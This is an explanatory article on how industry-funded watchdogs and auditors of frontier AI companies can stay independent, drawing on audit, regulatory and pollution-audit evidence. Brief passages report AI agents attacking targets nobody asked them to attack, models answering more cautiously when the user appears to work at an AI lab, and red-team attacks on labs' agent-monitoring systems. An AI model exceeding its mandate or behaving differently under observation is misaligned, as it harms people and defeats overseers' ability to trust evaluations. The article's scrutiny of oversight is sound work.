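# Industry-funded AI watchdogs: how to keep them independent of their funders

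## What makes a body independent of the industry that pays for it?

An industry-funded watchdog examines companies from the outside, reports what it finds, and is funded by those same companies. The arrangement is common. Companies pay the accountants who check their books and the laboratories that test their products. In the United States, lawsuits against tobacco companies, opioid sellers and Volkswagen have also led to bodies and funds financed by the defendants. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to pay for outside checks too.

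An AI company can hurt a watchdog by cutting its funding or by denying it access to models and records. Anyone can test a chatbot that is on sale, but only its developer can share the training records or provide a model before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, describes how assessors need a developer's cooperation to see its next model, which gives them a reason to go easy on the current one.

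A watchdog could refuse industry money, but other funding sources have their own weaknesses. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) reviews existing AI governance bodies and finds that new government institutes are politically fragile, universities close research centers that fit badly into their structure, and a body with a single donor has a single point of failure. Industry money has the advantage of being plentiful and coming from the people who create the risk. Whether a watchdog can accept it and stay independent depends on how much control the funders get with it.

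### Auditors, institutes and funds

An auditor examines a particular company and gives an opinion on it. A research institute studies a question, such as whether a product causes cancer, and its answer may hurt every company in the industry. A grant-making fund pays other people to do studies, so its power lies in choosing whom to pay and for what.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between "audit" and "evaluation", which people often use interchangeably. An evaluation measures some property of an AI model or of the organization that runs it, such as how often a chatbot gives usable help with a cyberattack. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is broader, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organization's records, technology and claims so that outsiders can trust the company's statements or know that it meets a standard. An audit of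 an AI company may well include evaluations, but it should also establish whether the model supplied for testing is the one customers use, and how the company makes decisions about safety. Outsiders can run some evaluations on a public product without asking anyone, but they can't do this kind of audit unless the company gives them access to its files.

### How the money reaches a watchdog

A settlement is an agreement that ends a lawsuit. The defendant usually pays and often accepts rules of conduct as well. A consent decree is a settlement that a court has made into an order. The National Health Law Program's *Q&A* (2019), a guide to Justice Department policy, explains how enforcement differs. If a party breaks an out-of-court settlement, the other side has to sue again for breach of contract, but if a party breaks a consent decree, the other side can file a motion for contempt of court.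 The judge also continues to supervise compliance with the decree. The City of Minneapolis' *Consent decree explained*, written about police reform, notes that a decree often names an independent monitor, whose team reports regularly to the court and the community.

Settlements and decrees can make a company pay, but someone must then hold the money. In a trust, trustees hold it and have a legal duty to use it for the purpose stated in the founding document. If the trust is irrevocable, the donor cannot take the money back. According to Wallsten, Meta funded its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust of $280 million.

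An endowment is money invested so that the returns pay an organization's running costs, and it has to be large. Wallsten's proposed institute would have about fourteen resident scholars and cost roughly $12 million a year. If it spent 4% of its capital annually, it would need $300 million to start.

A levy is a payment that the law requires from every company in a defined group, so no company can legally withhold its share because it disliked a report. The legislature can still lower the rate or spend the proceeds on something else.

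These arrangements can be combined. For example, a consent decree can order a company to pay a lump sum into a trust, and the trustees can manage the money as an endowment.

### Five controls

None of these legal forms alone makes a body independent. An irrevocable trust does little good if the donor picks the trustees. A more useful test is who holds each of five controls.

1. Who sets the budget? A payer that decides the amount every year can punish last year's report. Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's fee not to depend on its findings, but they add that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect favorable findings to bring the next contract. In other fields, a client becomes a recognized threat to independence when it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. With so few frontier AI companies to audit, a specialist firm would struggle to stay below that.
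2. Who appoints and removes the leaders? Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, list the details that count for government regulators, among them the length of the term, the number of parties involved in an appointment, the grounds for dismissal, and whether a term is renewable. A director who needs the payer's vote for a second term has a reason to be agreeable near the end of the first.
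3. Who chooses the subjects? A payer has no need to corrupt the answers if it can keep the questions harmless.
4. Who grants access to information? This covers documents, staff, unreleased products, and enough time with each of them.
5. Who decides what the body publishes, and when? Companies have a fair claim to correct factual errors in a draft. The same right can turn into a year of delay.

The checklist that Gilardi and Maggetti use covers budgets and appointments well but has almost nothing on access or publication, probably because they study public authorities, which can often demand documents by law. A private watchdog usually has to ask for them.

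A funder can weaken a watchdog with only one of the five controls. Suppose that four AI companies give an imaginary Harbor Institute an irrevocable endowment of $300 million. Universities appoint its board, and it picks its own subjects and publishes without showing anyone a draft. The companies control only its access to models before release, which each grants under a one-year agreement. In its first year, the institute reports that one company's safeguards fail in a third of its tests. The company doesn't complain, but its next agreement arrives two months late and cuts testing from ten weeks to ten days, which breaks no rule. The institute can't find much in that time, so its second report is thin. The other three companies notice that this worked. The institute's staff notice too, and start to phrase their findings more gently.

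A definition from accounting research helps to explain why one control can be enough. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes the economist Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. Quality is therefore the chance of discovering a breach multiplied by the chance of reporting it once discovered. A team that discovers 90% of breaches but reports only a tenth of those exposes 9% of all breaches, while a team that discovers 40% and reports every one exposes 40%.

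For a watchdog that can choose its subjects, the formula also needs s, the chance that it looks at the matter at all. The chance that a problem comes to light is then s × d × r. Control over subjects affects s, control over access affects d, and control over publication affects r. Budgets and appointments affect all three. Because the terms are multiplied, a funder can keep most problems hidden by driving just one of them close to zero. At the Harbor Institute, s and r started out close to 1, so the companies only had to lower d.

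Independence does not guarantee competence. Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff, and Gilardi and Maggetti count it as independent both formally and in practice. It still drew public blame for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence consists of rules, which *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* locates in the legal instruments that set up and govern an agency. Actual independence means that the body makes its daily decisions without bending to someone else's wishes.

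Auditors draw a similar distinction. IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international code of ethics for accountants, requires independence of mind, which means reaching a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgment. It also requires independence in appearance, which means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's integrity or objectivity. Under an older standard of the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies, an auditor must be intellectually honest to be independent, and must have no obligation to the client or interest in it to be recognized as independent. Read literally, the second condition is hard to meet for any auditor who hopes to be paid by the client again next year.

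The evidence on regulators suggests that a body's formal rules are not enough to show whether it is independent in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti compare sixteen European agencies, scoring each for formal independence and for actual independence from politicians. The two scores are only weakly related, with formal independence accounting for about 5% of the variation in actual independence. The fitted line has a slope of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43. Germany's financial regulator looks more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's looks less independent in practice than on paper. They conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

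With only sixteen agencies and an error that large, the data cannot rule out a substantial effect of the rules. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested the same link in Western Europe, using appointments of agencies' chief executives as the sign of actual independence, and found that formal independence matters. Good rules probably make actual independence more likely, but they don't guarantee it.

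Most of this research concerns independence from politicians, but a watchdog funded by industry also needs independence from its funders, and protection against one is not protection against the other. No company bought the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, yet Wallsten recounts that it acquired a new name and a very different mission in June 2025, within eighteen months of its creation. Gilardi and Maggetti remark that an agency cannot serve two masters, so one with little independence from politicians should have a lot from the industry. This may be true of regulators, but it is less reassuring for a body that depends on a state treasury to pass on its money and on the companies for access to their files.

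### Capture, diversion and lapse

Capture is the failure that people usually have in mind. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say that regulation is captured when the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. They think that observers diagnose capture far too readily. For example, in 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that regulated the railroads, because he expected the commission in charge to come round to the railroads' point of view as it aged. Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

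They ask for three pieces of evidence: an account of the public interest that others could try to refute, a policy shift away from that interest, and industry action strong enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

A definition of capture that requires intent fits watchdogs poorly, because their staff may soften drafts without being told to, as the Harbor Institute's do. Wallsten sees something like this in the Partnership on AI, a forum that technology companies founded and largely fund. He blames its drift toward consensus on its structure, not its leaders. So it makes sense to define a watchdog's capture more widely, as the funder coming to steer what the watchdog examines, finds or says, whether by giving instructions or because the watchdog is afraid to offend it. The drawback is that a wider definition makes accusations of capture easier. A mild report is not evidence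 of capture, because the company may have behaved well.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when regulation still serves the public better than no regulation would, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were removed or completely replaced. An auditor that misses some problems under pressure may still be worth keeping and reforming, but one that approves everything is worse than none because people rely on its approval.

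Diversion is a different failure, and it can happen without the payer's involvement. Someone, usually a government, spends money meant for one purpose on another. A state might receive $50 million a year to inspect an industry and use it to close a gap in the road budget, leaving the inspectors with nothing even though the industry has paid in full.

Lapse means the payments end, or shrink until the body can no longer do its work. This can happen without anyone deciding to cut them, because inflation reduces what a fixed payment can buy. At 3% inflation, a fixed payment of $10 million a year buys only about $5.5 million worth of work after twenty years.

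These three do not cover every way a body can close. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute, a prominent research group on AI governance, in April 2024, although Wallsten says the funding had not disappeared. The institute had a host with the power to close it, which is a problem of who controls the leadership rather than of money.

### A test of actual independence

The best evidence that a body is independent is that it has published findings that hurt its funder and kept its funding and leaders afterwards. This record matters most because formal rules are weak evidence of independence, and outsiders can't observe people's motives.

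"Costly" has to mean something like lost sales, a lawsuit, a new regulation or a delayed product. Recommendations that the company was happy to accept do not count. The second half of the test matters because a body may publish one harsh report and then be deterred from publishing another. IESBA lists the threat of dismissal over a disagreement as a form of intimidation, and a payer that punishes one director also warns the next. The payer may also wait until a contract runs out to retaliate, so a year of calm after a harsh report is not much reassurance.

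The test can mislead because directors also leave for ordinary reasons and budgets also fall in recessions. A body that has never published anything damaging to the industry may have been timid, or the industry may have behaved well, so the body should be judged "unknown" rather than "captured". The test also doesn't work for a new body, which can only be judged by reading its charter and contracts to see who holds each of the five controls.

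## Who checks frontier AI companies now, and who pays for it?

Most organizations that check frontier AI companies are only a few years old, so their funding and contracts matter as much as their short track records.

Outside assessment of frontier AI companies was still rudimentary in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues found that most assessments drew only on public information and products already on sale. When developers did share internal information, they typically did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. Developers could also influence the timing and scope of the work and what was published. Readers couldn't tell whether someone had softened a bad finding or left it out.

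The same paper grades audits on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At level one, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level four, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The best practice in the industry reached level one. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to move to level two soon, and they consider levels three and four not yet feasible. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI models, so the low grade is partly the field's assessment of its own work.

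### The evaluators and their money

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. It now also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts stayed below half of its funding.

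METR refuses money from AI companies but is still well funded. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors, and in August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It does accept a large and valuable supply of free tokens from the companies. Tokens are the units in which developers meter and sell the use of their models.

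Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It promotes audits and develops standards for them, but does not conduct them. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. The named funders include no frontier AI company, but AVERI has accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of such companies. Brundage defends this by saying that these people "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but employees who own shares in their company would also gain from lenient audits.

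One of AVERI's other funders, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and writes standards for AI systems, so it stands to gain business if audits become normal. Some of its staff co-wrote the AVERI-led paper. A funder can have a stake in what a body recommends even if it isn't an AI company, though that doesn't make the paper wrong.

The Youth AI Safety Institute openly takes company money. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films and games for parents, set it up in 2026 to test how AI products affect children and teenagers. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that the institute starts with an annual budget of $20 million from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and other donors. Common Sense says funders will have no say in the institute's operation or research.

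That promise covers leaders, subjects and publication, which are three of the five controls, but not the budget. Unless the donors have committed for many years, someone will have to raise the $20 million again, and donors who can leave have influence even if they have no formal say. Access is less of a worry here, because the institute can test products that families already use. Common Sense also has a record of harsh findings. It has warned that AI companion apps pose "unacceptable risks" to young people, and it has published risk ratings of ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok. The best test of the institute's independence will come when it gives an OpenAI or Anthropic product its worst rating and then asks for the next year's funding.

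Other bodies mix their funding sources. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, says in *Support us* that it gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google. It built a leading mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI, and people use such benchmarks to compare models, including OpenAI's. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave. Apollo Research works closely with developers. In July 2026, it and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The study required OpenAI's help because only OpenAI had those versions.

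The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so taxpayers fund its testing. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, praises how the institute and its American counterpart test models. Founders Pledge also donates to METR and partners with it, which suggests how small this field is.

The largest sums come from commercial arrangements. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's share would come to at least $200 million a year if spread evenly, ten times the budget of the Youth AI Safety Institute. Accenture will try to provoke Anthropic's models into misbehaving, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intended.

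A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A joint program this large is hard to reconcile with that standard. Accenture is large enough that the money might stay well below the 10% or 15% of fees that worries accountants, but it could matter a great deal to Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the work. Accenture also earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the developers. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

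### What obliges a company to have an auditor

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but gave no dates. The White House published the dates on December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

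The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve, then receive no report for a year.

Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement called auditee-pays. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In Desai's example, a developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope, and receive a favorable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The example is a good one, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry rules.

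After a bad report, the company's internal team is supposed to deal with the risks while the board committee oversees the findings and the response, so everyone involved belongs to the company. The accord may not stay voluntary, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An audit requirement does not by itself settle whether a company may choose a lenient auditor, or whether an auditor risks losing next year's fee by being strict.

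In the European Union, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. The code is a kind of blueprint for complying with the EU's AI Act, which, Kahn explains, does not explicitly call for audits of how companies evaluate their models. Free access spares an evaluator one large expense, but someone still has to pay its staff. The EU differs most from the White House in what can happen after a bad result. Founders Pledge described the European AI Office as due to become, on August 2, 2026, the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI. An evaluator's finding can therefore reach an authority that can act on it, whereas under the accord it goes to the company's own board.

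Anthropic has proposed a stricter framework than any of these. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article in The Decoder, says the framework would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from choosing the most lenient one.

### Evaluators inside the company

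In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for its competitors.

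Amodei offered the evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding merely because it was unfavorable.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two critics of the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies by his own count, called it "extremely naive". He said auditors need to talk to people, since a million documents can leave them as helpless as none. He also worries that auditors with a badge and a desk at the company will make friends with the staff over Friday drinks and then find it difficult to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for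 cultural capture".

Easing one of these worries can make the other worse. Auditors who spend their days talking to employees will learn more, but they will also like the employees more. In terms of the formula for audit quality, embedding raises the chance that auditors discover a problem and may lower the chance that they report it. Whether it helps depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either of them in an AI company.

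Chiodo thinks a company whose first proposal reserves the right to withhold information has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The word "proprietary" supports both views, because a company could apply it to almost anything it has not published.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), describes Anthropic's terms with METR, which were announced on October 15. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and details of model architecture.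 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

The last term is the most useful, since a company that abuses its right can expect its evaluators to complain in public. The architecture category could still matter a lot. In its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that monitoring the written reasoning of AI models was likely to work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this conclusion rested partly on architectural information showing that the companies' most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If a company redacts such details, METR can still publish its conclusion, but readers have to take it on trust.

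Embedding may also affect test results. Krywko reports that Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models' behavior changed slightly, and their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator who tests a model from inside the company might therefore get more cautious answers than other users would.

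By November, Amodei wanted legislation to cover embedded evaluators as well as testing and auditing (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Until a legislature passes such a law, the arrangement depends on Anthropic keeping its promise.

### Dependence without fees

METR refuses all fees but still depends on AI companies, most importantly for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026), a polemical essay that answers "No", argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can throw them out if they aren't agreeable. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because supervisors have the state behind them and a bank cannot remove them. Gyges also objects to the free tokens, which are worth millions of dollars and are the companies' main product, but this seems to me the lesser problem.

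With $71 million in commitments, METR could buy tokens for any model on sale, but it cannot buy access to unreleased models at any price.

Contract terms have improved. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that this work was not an audit, because METR had neither the right to disclose its findings nor enough access for a proper evaluation. For the Frontier Risk Report in 2026, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used in public. This was better than silence, but it left part of the fifth control with the companies. Outsiders also cannot see everything about these relationships. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, which apply to its dealings with labs and its funding as well as to secrets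 about models.

Staff move both ways between AI companies and the organizations that check them. Brundage came to auditing from OpenAI, and Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Kahn notes that the companies often lure away qualified people with lucrative offers. An evaluator who hopes for such an offer has a reason to be agreeable, even if their employer has never taken money from the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for moves into and out of the companies.

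Personal ties to AI companies can also call a watchdog's independence into question. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to step aside.

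According to Curi, some of METR's critics point to its links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Gyges notes that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI nonprofits, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Coefficient Giving also funded a RAND program that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where this money would end up, but admits to having no proof. If the grant is part of the $71 million, it makes up about a seventh of the total, a noticeable share but one METR could survive losing. Coefficient Giving also funds AVERI directly.

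METR takes no cash from the companies, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. Chiodo's own standard supports them, since he wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, and few people outside the labs have held those roles. This explains why evaluators have ties to the labs, but it does not show that the ties are harmless. Disclosure also has a limit, because readers learn from it that they should discount a report, but not by how much.

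METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its policies are, and it is mildly encouraging. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic later gave METR more access. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident in August, and its president testified about it to the US Senate in September. In October METR published a similar study of OpenAI's monitoring, which also found new vulnerabilities. Neither company has cut off METR's access so far, though companies have their own reasons to want holes in their monitoring found.

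Some White House officials and AI executives would like evaluators with fewer ties to the labs, and Curi mentions commercial firms such as the defense contractor Booz Allen as candidates. These firms may have fewer personal ties to Anthropic, but they work for paying clients, so hiring them would bring back the dependence on fees that METR set out to avoid.

A few like-minded donors can also narrow what evaluators study, even if they have no wish to protect any company. Duffy observes that existing AI safety organizations focus largely on dangers to society, up to human extinction, and much less on safety ratings that a parent could use. The institute that now plans to fill this gap depends partly on money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

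## Does who pays change what auditors and researchers find?

An auditor who finds a serious problem can lose money by reporting it or by issuing a false clean report. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client it expects to keep for five more years, or $1 million in total. Reporting the problem would raise the chance that the client leaves by 60 percentage points, an expected loss of $600,000. If the firm hides the problem, it has a 5% chance of being caught and losing $4 million in fines and business, an expected loss of $200,000. Hiding the problem therefore leaves the firm $400,000 better off on average.

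In general, a false clean report pays when

Δ × V > p × L

Here Δ is how much an unfavorable report raises the chance of losing the client, V is the value of the client's future business, p is the chance that a false report comes to light, and L is what the auditor then loses. To make honest reporting more profitable in the example through penalties alone, a regulator would have to more than triple either p, to above 15%, or L, to above $12 million. Raising L may have no effect on a small firm, because it can't lose more than it owns.

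Now suppose a third party picks the auditor, sets the fee and decides who does next year's audit. The client can no longer leave, so Δ falls to zero and the auditor loses no money by being honest. Even the expected penalty of $200,000 is now enough to deter a false report, unless the client offers a bribe. If a clean report is worth $500,000 to the client, it could offer the auditor a $300,000 bribe and both would gain. Somebody therefore has to check the auditor's work. If checks raise the chance of detection to 20%, the expected penalty becomes $800,000, which is more than the client would be willing to pay.

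These numbers are invented, and they leave out conscience and professional pride. But they suggest that a client's influence over its auditor comes mainly from being able to leave. A client has much less influence when it must pay a fixed fee to an auditor it did not choose, even though it is still funding the audit.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a change in who pays auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

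The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

Prices were further evidence that many auditors skipped some of the readings and made up the numbers. Plants that reported a payment had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. An auditor who took every reading at such a plant would have lost about 16,000 rupees at the average price.

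The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised. This was enough to cover the average cost of an audit and leave a small profit.
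3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" happened, but nobody announced the visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

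Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of the plants under the old rules, whose auditors had not been warned that this could happen. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), but only 19% of the backcheck readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the law.

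The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, or 23 percentage points, but did not eliminate them. Under the new rules, 39% of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. They were dishonest at plants under the old rules but fairly honest at plants under the new ones, where they reported more violations. Better auditors signing up for the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

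About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually spread) lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed because the cleanup happened at the dirtiest plants.

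The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases when a plant slightly exceeded the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty, so an accurate audit may change little if nobody acts on it.

The result on emissions is less secure than the result on false reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings were real, since those plants had a history of violations.

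The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. The researchers introduced the new rules as a package and had too few plants to test each part separately, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the backchecks or the accuracy bonus.

There is suggestive evidence about two of them, the bonus and the backchecks. Reported pollution under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when the bonus began. Auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a backcheck at one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomized, so other causes are possible.

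Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Auditors could simply keep the extra money if higher pay came without checks, and plants would still look for lenient auditors if there were checks but no assignment. This fits the formula above, in which assignment and fixed pay reduce Δ, backchecks raise p, and the bonus raises L. The experiment lasted only two years, though, and the researchers warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

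### Factory inspections and bond ratings

Outside Gujarat, the evidence on auditors is observational. Clothing, electronics and toy brands have the factories that supply them inspected for problems such as child labor and blocked fire exits. The brands pay for these inspections or sometimes make the factory pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared inspections of the same factory at different times. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

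This is a much smaller effect than in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay, so a paying factory had less opportunity to shop for a lenient auditor. If this is right, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. But the two studies measure different things. Short and colleagues had no backchecks, so they couldn't tell how many violations auditors missed or hid when the brand paid.

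Nobody assigned the payer at random either. A factory might have started paying around the time its conditions improved, which would make factory-paid inspections look lenient. People at the auditing company told the researchers that a factory's record didn't determine who paid. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Who paid also mattered only slightly more than the audit team's gender mix. Teams of men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before recorded 4% fewer than teams new to it. That small effect gives some support to the worry that evaluators embedded in an AI company will grow too friendly with its staff.

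Credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, come closer to an experiment because two rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers at different times. Moody's switched four years before its rival S&P, which followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978.

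While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. The comparison with Moody's rules out a general change in the bond market as the cause.

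Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency better access to private information.

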